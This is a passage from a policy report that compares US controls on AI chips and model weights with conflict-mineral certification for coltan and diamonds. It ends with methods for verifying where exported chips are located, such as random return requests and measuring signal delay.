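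No licence was needed if BIS had approved the designer by name or if the designer met the conditions to count as "authorized". Certain foundries and approved packaging companies could also remove the need for a licence by certifying that the finished chip was not controlled.

The rule had a legal weakness because its worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. After the May 2025 announcement that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it no longer needed a licence to send dies to an unvetted company in Singapore or Malaysia. Senator Elizabeth Warren described this problem in a July 2026 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would break the rules, but he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

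Republicans shared the concern. In June Senator Jim Banks and a Democratic colleague had warned that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could order custom chips from TSMC, according to the Miami Herald. In August Moolenaar urged BIS to state that the foundry rule still applied, Alper reported for Reuters. For eighteen months, companies' compliance depended partly on how their lawyers interpreted a press release. Moolenaar wrote that many in the industry appeared to be treating the licence requirement as still in force, so the gap may have done little damage.

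BIS closed the gap on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to send a covered advanced die to any destination if the die's designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS also removed two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, another country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or one of the five newly controlled countries. For these designers, a certificate about the finished chip is generally no longer enough.

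Under the current rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to fill Sophgo's order, whatever Sophgo said about the dies. A front company would now have to win approval itself or find an approved designer willing to place the order. CSIS considers the second a real risk because the revenue would be tempting. Months after the original rule took effect, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting networking chips from TSMC through shell companies.

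### Where models can be controlled

A model's weights start out in one company's storage, which makes them easier to guard at first than chips, which pass through several factories. Only a few developers train the leading closed models, and the best of these are American. Each developer knows which file it has to protect and does not have to release it to anyone. But vetting buyers does not stop theft, so control at this stage depends on security.

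To serve customers, the developer has to put copies of the model weights on many servers, some of which may belong to cloud partners. These partners are usually few and large, and the developer can negotiate the right to inspect them. The US government can also apply controls to them if they are American or need American chips. Someone could copy the weights from any site that holds them, so using fewer sites makes them somewhat more secure.

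Every customer request passes through the access interface, where the developer can refuse it or close the account. A government can also act there, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. As with distillation, the difficulty is knowing who the customers are.

Many people download open weights from hosting sites such as Hugging Face. A host can recognise a model file and remove it, but it can't stop people who already have the file from sharing it directly or uploading it elsewhere, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. If 10,000 people download a model in its first week and 99% of them agree to delete it when the host does, the other 100 still have complete copies, and any one of them could supply everyone else.

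The decision to publish the weights is therefore the last effective point of control over them. After that, a government can still restrict the chips that people need to run or retrain the model on a large scale. CSIS suggests that advantage in AI may be shifting from weights, which a company has to keep secret, to data centres, which it can physically control.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

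A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei and to help Huawei improve. American manufacturers also lose revenue. Commenting on the October 2023 controls, their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told BIS that overseas markets provide more than 80% of US chip sales and help to pay for research (SIA, 2024). The association has an interest in fewer restrictions, but sales do help to fund research.

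Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. The effort predates the AI chip controls. By 2020 the Communist Party had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to have TSMC make an AI chip for that market. Controls have probably increased the effort's urgency and funding, but it is hard to say by how much.

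The effect of controls also depends on the stage at which a government applies them. A ban on finished Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, while controls on foundries, chipmaking tools and HBM make it harder for Huawei to supply them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that Chinese designers now have to make their advanced AI chips domestically. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but could make more than 5 million with enough HBM. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to prioritize Huawei.

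So far, controls on the earlier stages seem to have delayed substitutes more than chip bans have encouraged them. That could change if Huawei succeeds in building its own EUV machine. ASML would then no longer be a chokepoint for China, and the United States could not make it one again by tightening a rule.

Better software can also substitute for chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to get more from the computing power they have. This gives less reason to expect chip controls to keep any particular ability out of China for long. Extra chips are still useful, since a developer with ten times as many can use the same methods. CSIS notes that American companies have generally used such savings to train more capable models.

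### Costs for allies and movement to other stages

Most of the narrowest stages are outside the United States, so American controls restrict other countries' companies. Since December 2024, US rules have covered foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one American chip, and BIS presumes that all tools do, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The rules did not apply to every sale, and the United States has routinely exempted Japanese and Dutch companies because their governments have their own controls.

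The exemptions avoid some disputes but leave gaps. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of tools. American suppliers lose those sales, and China still gets the equipment. In spring 2026 Moolenaar urged the administration to control Dutch shipments to advanced Chinese factories whether or not the Dutch government acted. That would close the gap faster, but the United States also depends on Dutch officials to watch ASML.

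The foundry rule also burdens companies in friendly countries. A chip designer headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, because Israel is outside the eligible country groups. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for such companies unless BIS has already approved them by name. Chatham House says frequent changes in American policy make it hard for suppliers in Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands to plan.

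Chinese buyers have also moved to other stages of the chain when one became harder to use. According to CSIS, The Information found almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were legal. National Law Review reports that as the rules tightened, demand for chips shifted from China to data centres in neighbouring countries. Huawei obtained dies when it could not order chips openly, and HBM arrived on chips that nobody intended to use.

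These detours have limits, however, because someone can end the contract for a rented chip and a stockpile of dies runs out. Chatham House recommends combining limits on computing power with controls on access to models and checks on cloud customers, because all three together are harder to get around. Allies would need to cooperate, since buyers would otherwise look for a country that had left one out.

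### China's own controls

Other countries can use chokepoints against the United States. In 2025 China cut off the United States' supply of rare-earth minerals and magnets. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume chip sales to China to restart those shipments.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or APIs. The American letters about Claude, by contrast, also restricted such access. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls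 are not final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases, which the government could not take back. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If that process covers the release of model weights, Chinese officials could stop a model before anyone abroad had a copy. Foreign companies that build on Chinese open models would keep the versions they had downloaded but could lose access to later ones.

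## How are minerals checked, and how well does it work?

For more than twenty years, governments, manufacturers and campaigners have tried to stop armed groups from paying for wars with minerals. They began with diamonds and moved on to tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG). The 3TG rules have been tested mainly in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where armed groups and the Congolese army have both made money from small mines. The rules are meant to make ore hard to sell unless the seller can show that it came from a mine with no ties to either.

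### From the pit to the circuit board

Coltan, the ore of tantalum, often comes from artisanal mines, where people dig with hand tools. Diggers sell it to traders, who take it by motorbike or lorry to an exporter in a city such as Kigali, Rwanda. The exporter combines bags from several mines into one shipment, usually for an international trading company that sells it to a smelter. The smelter extracts the tantalum with heat and acid and sells it as powder, wire or ingots. Component makers use most of it for capacitors, which store small amounts of electric charge on the circuit boards of phones, cars and computers.

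This chain has far fewer firms in the middle than at either end. The region's main tracing scheme covers about 3,000 mining sites, according to a researchers' overview on allAfrica. In *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), the campaign group Global Witness identifies eight smelters that processed the bulk of Rwanda's coltan exports between 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand.

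Smelting also destroys the physical evidence of origin. Grains of ore contain other minerals and trace elements that are typical of a particular deposit, but the smelter removes these as impurities. Smelters also usually mix ore from different places, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC major electronic firms allegedly sourcing conflict coltan* (2026) notes. A capacitor maker can test how pure its tantalum powder is, but not which mine it came from. Buyers therefore treat the smelters as the chokepoint, even though about five companies dominate the market for tantalum capacitors and would be just as easy to supervise.

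### The OECD's five steps and the smelter audits

Most checks follow guidance that the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, first issued in 2011. It asks companies to take five steps:

1. Adopt a sourcing policy and keep records of suppliers.
2. Find out where the minerals come from and assess the risks.
3. Act on those risks, and stop buying at once from a supplier with a reasonable risk of links to conflict or serious abuses.
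4. Have independent auditors examine the smelters' checks.
5. Report on all this publicly every year.

A phone maker that follows the guidance identifies the smelters in its supply chain and finds out whether they have passed an audit. The smelters are responsible for investigating the earlier stages of the supply chain, so the phone maker does not have to trace all of its tantalum back to a mine.

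The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), which electronics industry groups founded in 2008, runs the leading audit programme. Independent auditors review a smelter's policies, supplier records and risk assessments. Companies further down the supply chain rely heavily on these audits. When Global Witness asked Samsung about tantalum from Ningxia Orient, a state-owned Chinese smelter, Samsung replied that it had no concerns and referred to the smelter's RMI audit.

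The auditors judge whether the smelter has a sound process but do not trace each batch themselves. For ore from risky areas, they also review whether the mines could have produced what the smelter bought. But neither the smelter nor its auditor usually knows how much other smelters bought from the same mine. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and three smelters each buy 6 tonnes a month that supposedly came from it. Each auditor sees a plausible 6 tonnes, although the smelters' purchases from the mine total 18. To catch this, an auditor would need records from at least one other smelter.

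Just Security's *Getting Critical Minerals Certification and Due Diligence Right In the DRC-Rwanda Accord* argues more broadly, based on its author's 15 years of work in the field, that due diligence has often become paperwork that companies can show an auditor, while nobody examines why they decided to buy a particular shipment. The author wants auditors to test those decisions.

### Disclosure laws in the United States and Europe

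In July 2010 the US Congress required some of these checks in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It applies to companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and whose products need any of the 3TG metals. These companies must ask whether the metals came from the DRC or one of the nine countries around it. If they have reason to think so, they must investigate the source and chain of custody and publish a report.

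Section 1502 lets companies buy conflict minerals, but Congress expected publicity to discourage them. The courts and the SEC have since weakened the law. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that forcing companies to state that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that reported on their initial inquiry but left out the fuller investigation.

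The European Union's Regulation 2017/821, which has applied since January 2021, covers an earlier stage of the supply chain. It requires firms that import 3TG ores and metals into the EU above set quantities, such as 100 kilograms of gold a year, to follow the OECD's steps for conflict-affected areas anywhere in the world. Importers of finished phones or servers have no duties under it. In 2025 the EU recognised RMI's audit programme, so importers can now use it to show that they have done their checks. Any weakness in those audits therefore also affects compliance with the regulation.

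### Grading mines and tagging bags

Audits at the smelter are only as good as the information that comes with the ore. In the Great Lakes region of Africa, a group of governments called the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region has graded mines by colour since 2011. AllAfrica's overview gives the criteria:

| Grade | Condition of the site | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Armed groups present, security forces involved in mining, or children under 15 or pregnant women at work | Forbidden |
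| Yellow | Partly satisfactory | Allowed for six months while conditions improve |
| Green | Under the authorities' control, without serious abuses | Allowed for a year, renewable |
| Blue (since 2021) | Not yet inspected, or the last grade has expired, with no known problem | Allowed for up to 36 months before an inspection |

The region's governments added the blue grade because the Congolese authorities lacked the staff and money to inspect every site. The grade keeps diggers in work while they wait for an inspection, but it also lets ore from uninspected mines into the certified supply. A green grade can also be out of date, since an armed group can arrive the day after the inspectors leave.

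The second local check is a numbered tag on each bag. The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), an industry scheme founded in 2009, supplies the tags in the DRC, Rwanda and neighbouring countries. An official is supposed to attach a tag where the bag starts its journey and record the tag's number and the bag's weight. Buyers can then trace the numbers back to a mine. ITSCI also publishes reports of incidents, such as missing tags or mines that sell more than they seem able to produce.

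A tag identifies the bag, but it cannot show that the ore inside came from the mine on the record. Tags are also worth money whenever tagged ore sells for more than untagged ore, which gives an official on a modest salary a good reason to sell them. If tagged coltan fetched $44 a kilogram and untagged coltan 30% less, the tag on a 50-kilogram bag would be worth $660.

ITSCI has a conflict of interest too, because much of its income depends on how much ore passes through its system. Refusing doubtful ore costs it money, at least in the short term. But accepting such ore could damage its reputation, and RMI stopped recognising the scheme in 2023.

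### Testing the ore itself

German government scientists developed the analytical fingerprint, a way to check where ore came from without relying on paperwork. A laboratory measures the minerals and trace elements in a sample and compares them with samples from known mines. Congolese ore in a bag with a Rwandan tag would then stand out, even if every document was in order. The method works best on ore from a single deposit, because blending ores obscures the chemical pattern, and it requires reliable reference samples collected beforehand.

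Global Witness, citing an expert involved in the matter, reports that Rwanda questions the test's reliability and has repeatedly refused to use it. As a result, a tool that cost millions of dollars has never served its intended purpose. Some traders say they use similar tests on their own purchases, but they choose the samples and keep the results.

A routine laboratory test can raise suspicion about a mineral's origin. Exporters have their coltan tested for tantalum content, which largely determines its price. Global Witness saw the result for one Rwandan sample that contained over 41% tantalum, much more than Rwandan coltan typically contains. This gave the laboratory, the exporter and the buyer a reason to ask where the sample came from, though it does not prove that it was Congolese.

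### Diamonds and the Kimberley Process

Governments certify rough diamonds under the Kimberley Process, which began in January 2003. The diamonds may cross a border only in a sealed container with a certificate from the exporting government. Members may trade rough diamonds only with other members, which include nearly all the countries that produce or cut diamonds. They publish statistics and visit one another to review controls. An exporting country that refuses to take part loses most of the market, which is a stronger penalty than any in the OECD's guidance.

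The scheme defines conflict diamonds narrowly, as rough stones that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments, so abuses by a government's own forces do not count. In 2008 soldiers in Zimbabwe killed many diggers at the Marange diamond fields. The members still agreed in 2011 to allow exports from Marange, and Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left it a month later.

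Decisions also require consensus. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia and a few allies blocked a discussion of Russian diamonds, and the G7 countries had to impose their own ban. Just Security concludes that governments are unwilling to judge whether a country's minerals are too risky to trade, and that individual countries have to make that judgment through sanctions.

The members did suspend the Central African Republic's diamond exports in May 2013, after rebels took the capital. UN investigators estimated that smugglers still took about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the country by late 2014. The suspension covered documented exports but did little to stop smuggling, because diamonds are easy to hide. A dealer in a neighbouring country can mix smuggled stones with local ones and obtain a genuine certificate for the parcel.

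Supporters credit the scheme with reducing conflict diamonds from as much as 15% of the trade in the 1990s to less than 1%. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, which accounted for much of the problem, had ended by 2002. The certificates, introduced in 2003, may have helped keep the share low, but they can't have caused the earlier fall.

### Who earns money from Rubaya

The mines near the town of Rubaya, in Congo's North Kivu province, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. UN investigators found that militiamen were active there in 2023 and 2024, while the mines had a green grade. ITSCI stopped tagging Rubaya's ore in December 2023. By then the rebel group M23 had taken the main roads, and it captured the mines in April 2024. UN experts say Rwanda's army backs M23, but Rwanda denies this.

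M23 makes money from the mines mainly by taxing them. It set up what UN experts called a "mining ministry" and collected at least $800,000 a month in taxes on coltan production and trade, allAfrica reported in January 2025. Traders must show a receipt to pass roadblocks. The estimate comes from a December 2024 UN report, so it covers only the first months of the occupation.

A rough calculation supports it. Global Witness says traders pay taxes of $4 a kilogram to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government. UN experts estimated that more than 120 tonnes a month crossed into Rwanda between May and October 2024. At that volume, M23 would collect $480,000 a month, and the two taxes together would raise $840,000.

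Reuters' *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says* cites M23 officials who gave a different rate, 15% of what traders pay the diggers. One Rwandan exporter's coltan was worth about $44 a kilogram in 2024. Fifteen per cent of that is $6.60, or $792,000 a month on 120 tonnes, but diggers receive less than the export price, so the levy would raise less. The UN figure is therefore near the top of what these rates would yield, unless M23 had other charges or moved more ore. By 2025 it was probably moving more, since UN experts counted 195 tonnes in the last week of March.

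The miners gain much less. Amnesty International's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* describes M23 fighters forcing people to work underground near Rubaya, often for more than a week at a time. Several landslides have killed hundreds of miners since the takeover.

### How the ore becomes Rwandan

Smugglers used to carry coltan into Rwanda at night by remote paths. Since M23 took the city of Goma in January 2025, much of the coltan has gone through Goma's main border post, and Global Witness watched Rwandan officials record some of it. Traders then take it to Kigali, where exporters often mix it with local ore.

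Four traders who sold smuggled Rubaya coltan told Global Witness that it left with ITSCI tags. One said the exporter's own staff attached them in Kigali. Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed, and a third said he received his in a border town in the DRC. The traders were anonymous, and some may have exaggerated. But two exporters also offered to buy Rubaya coltan from a Global Witness researcher posing as a trader, and to help with the border crossing.

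Seven companies shipped almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness says at least five of them bought ore from Rubaya. Several have denied buying smuggled ore, now or in the past, and others did not reply.

Rwanda also appears to export more tantalum than it mines. Officially, it produced 350 tonnes in 2024 but exported about 715, according to Swissinfo. These figures presumably count only the metal in the ore, since the ore itself weighed at least 2,300 tonnes. A Rwandan agency has put annual production of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes. According to Bloomberg's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*, UN experts say the country's own statistics office, geological studies and ITSCI's records contradict this. The Rwandan government replies that its mining sector is regulated and has proper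 certification.

Boss Mining Solution shows how much mineral checks depend on production figures that outsiders cannot verify. It was the first company that UN experts named as a buyer of smuggled coltan after M23 took Rubaya. Its managing director denies this. According to Reuters, the company exported at least 150 tonnes in 2024, and an employee said two mines linked to it produced 18 tonnes a month, which would be more than enough to account for those exports. But when a Thai smelter audited one of the mines in 2018, it recorded 2.3 tonnes a month. At that rate, two such mines would produce about 55 tonnes a year.

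The latest report from the UN Group of Experts on the DRC, *5 June 2026 letter from the Group of Experts* (2026), found that M23 was still smuggling minerals from Rubaya and nearby sites to Rwanda. According to AP's *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo* (2026), the experts describe a parallel economy in which companies linked to Rwanda export what Congolese miners dig. Rwanda and the DRC had signed a peace agreement in December 2025, but M23 had not withdrawn.

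### ITSCI's reply

ITSCI answered the June report with its own export data. It says that its tagged exports of tantalum ore from Rwanda fell in 2025 while the country's total rose, so the increase cannot have passed through its system. It gives the changes in tonnes and per cent, from which one can work out approximate totals:

| Rwanda's tantalum ore exports | 2024, tonnes | 2025, tonnes | Change |
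|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged by ITSCI | 2,430 | 2,110 | −13% |
| Recorded by Rwanda's central bank | 2,360 | 2,570 | +9% |
| Recorded as imports by other countries | 2,960 | 3,310 | +12% |

The decline is evidence in ITSCI's favour. ITSCI has suspended six exporters and stopped giving tags to several mining companies that also used another tracing service, because they could have used one scheme's tags to cover ore from the other. ITSCI had also disputed the UN's estimate that 120 tonnes a month were smuggled in 2024, because its tagged exports grew by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high before M23 arrived, so the growth in exports does not measure all of the smuggling.

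ITSCI also points out that it covers only about half of Rwanda's exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten. But going by the totals in the table, it tagged roughly four-fifths of official tantalum exports in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2024. A fall in tagged exports also doesn't show that the ore still in the system was Rwandan. If a mine's output drops and its owner makes up the shortfall with smuggled ore, the tagged total stays the same.

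Suspensions have had limited effect because exporters can find other ways to sell. ITSCI suspended Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and the exporter began working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, the same month. After Sunrise Metal Company was suspended and stopped exporting, a new company with the same address began selling to three of Sunrise's former customers. Global Witness suspects that smuggled coltan has entered Better Mining's system too, which Better Mining denies.

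### What the smelter audits found

All eight smelters passed their RMI audits in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period after M23 took the mines. Global Witness believes that at least four of the smelters had probably processed ore linked to the conflict. The audit reports for two smelters indicated that they bought nothing from high-risk areas, although customs data showed them buying from Rwanda in the same period.

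RMI rejects as unfounded the claim that its audits cannot ensure that smelters are conflict-free. It says ore can take a long time to arrive, citing a shipment that spent more than a year in a warehouse, so an audit may have covered older purchases than the customs data suggest. Such delays might explain some of the mismatches, but RMI declined to identify the shipment, and auditors still cannot see how much other smelters bought from a mine. All four smelters deny buying conflict material, and Ulba, the one in Kazakhstan, says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

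The tantalum may have ended up in products from many companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Toyota and Sony all list at least one of the smelters in question in their supply chains, but this does not show that a particular chip or car contains Rubaya's ore. Apple decided certification was no longer enough and told its suppliers to have smelters stop buying from the DRC and Rwanda. Global Witness and Amnesty International call for a halt to most purchases of Rwandan coltan. That would put pressure on M23, but it would also hurt Rwandan miners who have nothing to do with the war.

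### Effects on violence and incomes

Something similar happened after Congress passed section 1502. In September 2010 the Congolese president suspended artisanal mining in three eastern provinces for six months. In April 2011, shortly after mining resumed, many international buyers stopped accepting untagged ore, and few Congolese mines could yet supply tagged ore. *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?* (Laura Seay, 2012) calls the result a de facto ban that put between tens of thousands and two million miners out of work, a range that shows how little was known about the workforce.

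In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Dominic Parker and colleagues combined household survey data on births with mine locations. They compared infant deaths near mines covered by the new rules with those elsewhere, before and after the rules took effect. They estimate that the probability of an infant's death in the affected villages rose by at least 143%, and they found some evidence that mothers had less money for health care. An estimate that large, based on relatively few deaths, is bound to be imprecise, but it is consistent with a sudden loss of income.

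In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, Parker and Vadheim (2017) compared conflict events across Congolese territories with different numbers of mines. They found that after the rules came in, looting of civilians increased and battles shifted towards gold mines. They argue that a militia that taxes a mine has an interest in keeping the diggers alive and working. When the ore becomes hard to sell, the militia loses its tax income and may rob villages or fight over gold, which is much easier to smuggle.

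In *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018), Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis to 2015 with a larger set of mines. They estimate that in territories with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the averages before the law.

Both studies depend on the assumption that violence in mining and non-mining territories would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is uncertain because the original M23 rebellion broke out in 2012. The studies also can't fully separate the effects of the American law from those of the Congolese suspension.

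In a later, more favourable study, *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024), Bok Baik and colleagues found that companies used more certified smelters after they began filing reports, and that conflict fell in 3TG mining areas relative to areas without such mines. The early losses may have occurred partly because the controls started before enough mines had tags. But the study's data provide little evidence about Rubaya after M23 captured it.

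The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed section 1502 repeatedly. It took a random sample of the 1,321 reports that companies filed in 2014 and estimated that 67% of the companies could not determine where their minerals came from. None could say whether their purchases had benefited armed groups. Determining origin is the easier task, and the share of companies that reached at least a preliminary conclusion about it rose from 30% in 2014 to 56% in 2018.

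A 2024 GAO review, based partly on the agency's own statistical analysis of violence and mine locations, found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It associated the rule with a spread of violence around small gold mines. Stoop and colleagues also found the harm concentrated around gold, so the rules may have made the other three metals less attractive to armed groups for a time. M23's tax receipts at Rubaya suggest that this effect ended once an armed group controlled both the mines and a road to a country whose officials would supply the tags.

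## How can a chip's location and user be checked after sale?

A working AI chip can be identified by a secret key that the manufacturer stores inside it, whereas a tag on a bag of coltan identifies only the bag. The chip is also of little use until someone installs it in a building with plenty of power. Checks can therefore continue after the sale, where the chips are used. This makes it less important to follow every server through distributors and resellers, a chain that Huang told the Senate was too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times.

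Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten checks that they think could be in place within about a year. They separate three questions: where a chip is, who controls it, and what they do with it. An acceptable answer to one question can hide a problem with another. For example, a server may be in Malaysia, as its licence requires, while a barred company rents it remotely from Shanghai.

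BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could do most of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit auditors, but no such system exists yet.

| Method | Question | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Where | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Where | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Where | Medium | Synthetic video |
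| Guided video tour | Where | Medium | Synthetic video |
| Random return requests | Where | High | Needs a chip registry and secure storage |
| Signal delay | Where | High | Blind until the chip is running |
| Deeper customer checks | Who | Medium | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of customer checks | Who | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | What for | Low | Front companies |
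| Audits of rented capacity | What for | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

A "high" rating means that even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the check hard to evade. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

### Paper trails and a chip registry

An auditor can trace chips through their documents by picking some at random and following each one from the manufacturer's invoice through the air waybill and warehouse receipts to the data centre's intake log. The names, quantities and destinations should match the licence, if there is one. The method is cheap because software can do much of the comparison.

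An audit of paperwork is also easy to defeat, since a forger can produce documents that agree with one another. An American auditor may also be unable to make a foreign reseller open its books. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is most useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. These companies have some legal reason to look for diversion. They are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it, but warning signs oblige them to ask questions, and BIS does not let them avoid knowledge by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

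A central registry that listed the current owner and address of every chip by serial number would make tracing and most other checks more useful. BIS has export filings that show what left the United States, but not who has each chip now. With a registry, officials could spot a serial number that appeared at two sites, or a small company that had bought more chips than its building could hold. An inspector who counts 5,000 genuine chips can tell that 3,000 are missing only if a record shows there should be 8,000.

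BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres it has pre-approved under its Validated End User programme. Extending these requirements to every chip owner would be much harder, because a registry would miss resales abroad unless foreign governments and resellers reported them.

### Looking at the hardware

Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends its inventory and a plan of its server racks. Inspectors compare a sample of serial numbers with the records and take photographs. Travel and staff time make this expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for risky exports and for sites where another check has found something odd.

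The Super Micro case shows how inspectors can be deceived during a site visit. Besides the dummy servers, the indictment describes a defendant who posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who meets the inspectors. The most convincing test of the hardware is to request an attestation from the chips in a running server, since a dummy has no key to sign one.

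Cameras would let inspectors check a data centre without travelling to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in sealed housings that show signs of tampering, and a data centre could install something similar. Each camera would be in view of another, so anyone who covered one would be recorded. An employee could also carry a camera through the building while an auditor gave directions remotely.

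Someone could fake the video feed. An auditor can make this harder by asking for things nobody could have prepared, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. The camera can also sign its footage with its own key. Footage of an open server is still weaker evidence than an attestation, because a good replica may have convincing parts inside.

Inspecting only the sites that a government or company has declared can miss undeclared ones. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected mainly declared facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, a camera in a declared data centre in Malaysia can't show whether there is a second, undeclared one.

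Random return requests bring the chip to the inspector. BIS would draw serial numbers from the registry and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The owner would have to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip secretly from another country. The office would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a chip marked with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

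### How many chips to check

Nobody can examine every chip, but a fairly small random sample can reveal that many are missing. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, each random check has a probability of 1 − *p* of picking a chip that is present, so the probability that *n* checks find no missing chips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of a large stock of chips is missing, inspectors who check 29 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, because the probability that all 29 are present is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If only 1% is missing, they need about 300 checks for the same chance.

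| Share missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Twenty-nine checks are about as informative for 100,000 chips as for 10,000, because the size of the stock hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample. In Megaspeed's case, about 37% of the imported chips did not appear in Nvidia's count. If all of those were missing, seven serial numbers drawn at random from the import records would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Finding a missing chip would justify an investigation but would not prove smuggling.

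The calculation works only if the inspector draws the sample from a full list, because an operator who chooses which racks to show can hide any gap. The inspector must also be able to tell a real chip from a dummy. Suppose dummies have replaced 10% of the chips and the inspector recognises one dummy in five. Each check then has only a 2% chance of finding a missing chip, so the inspector needs 149 checks instead of 29. An inspector who recognises no dummies could examine the entire stock and still report that every chip was present.

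A request to return a sample of chips would disrupt a small data centre more than a large one. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small because operators already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. That is about five chips, so a request for 29 would equal about six years of replacements. An operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year at the same rate, so 29 more would be a minor nuisance. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacements while it examined the originals.

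### Measuring distance by signal delay

Checking by signal delay, also called ping-based verification, needs no visit. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location measures how quickly a chip can answer it:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows that this particular chip answered. The number was new, so nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
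4. The server converts the time between challenge and answer into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is no further away than *vt*/2. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip, or 5 milliseconds each way, puts the chip within about 1,000 km. Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

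The chip is usually much closer to the server than the limit, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and signing takes time. If the chip needed 4 of the 10 milliseconds to sign, the signal travelled for only 6, and the fibre limit falls to 600 km. But the server can subtract the signing time only if its operator knows the least time the chip could have taken.

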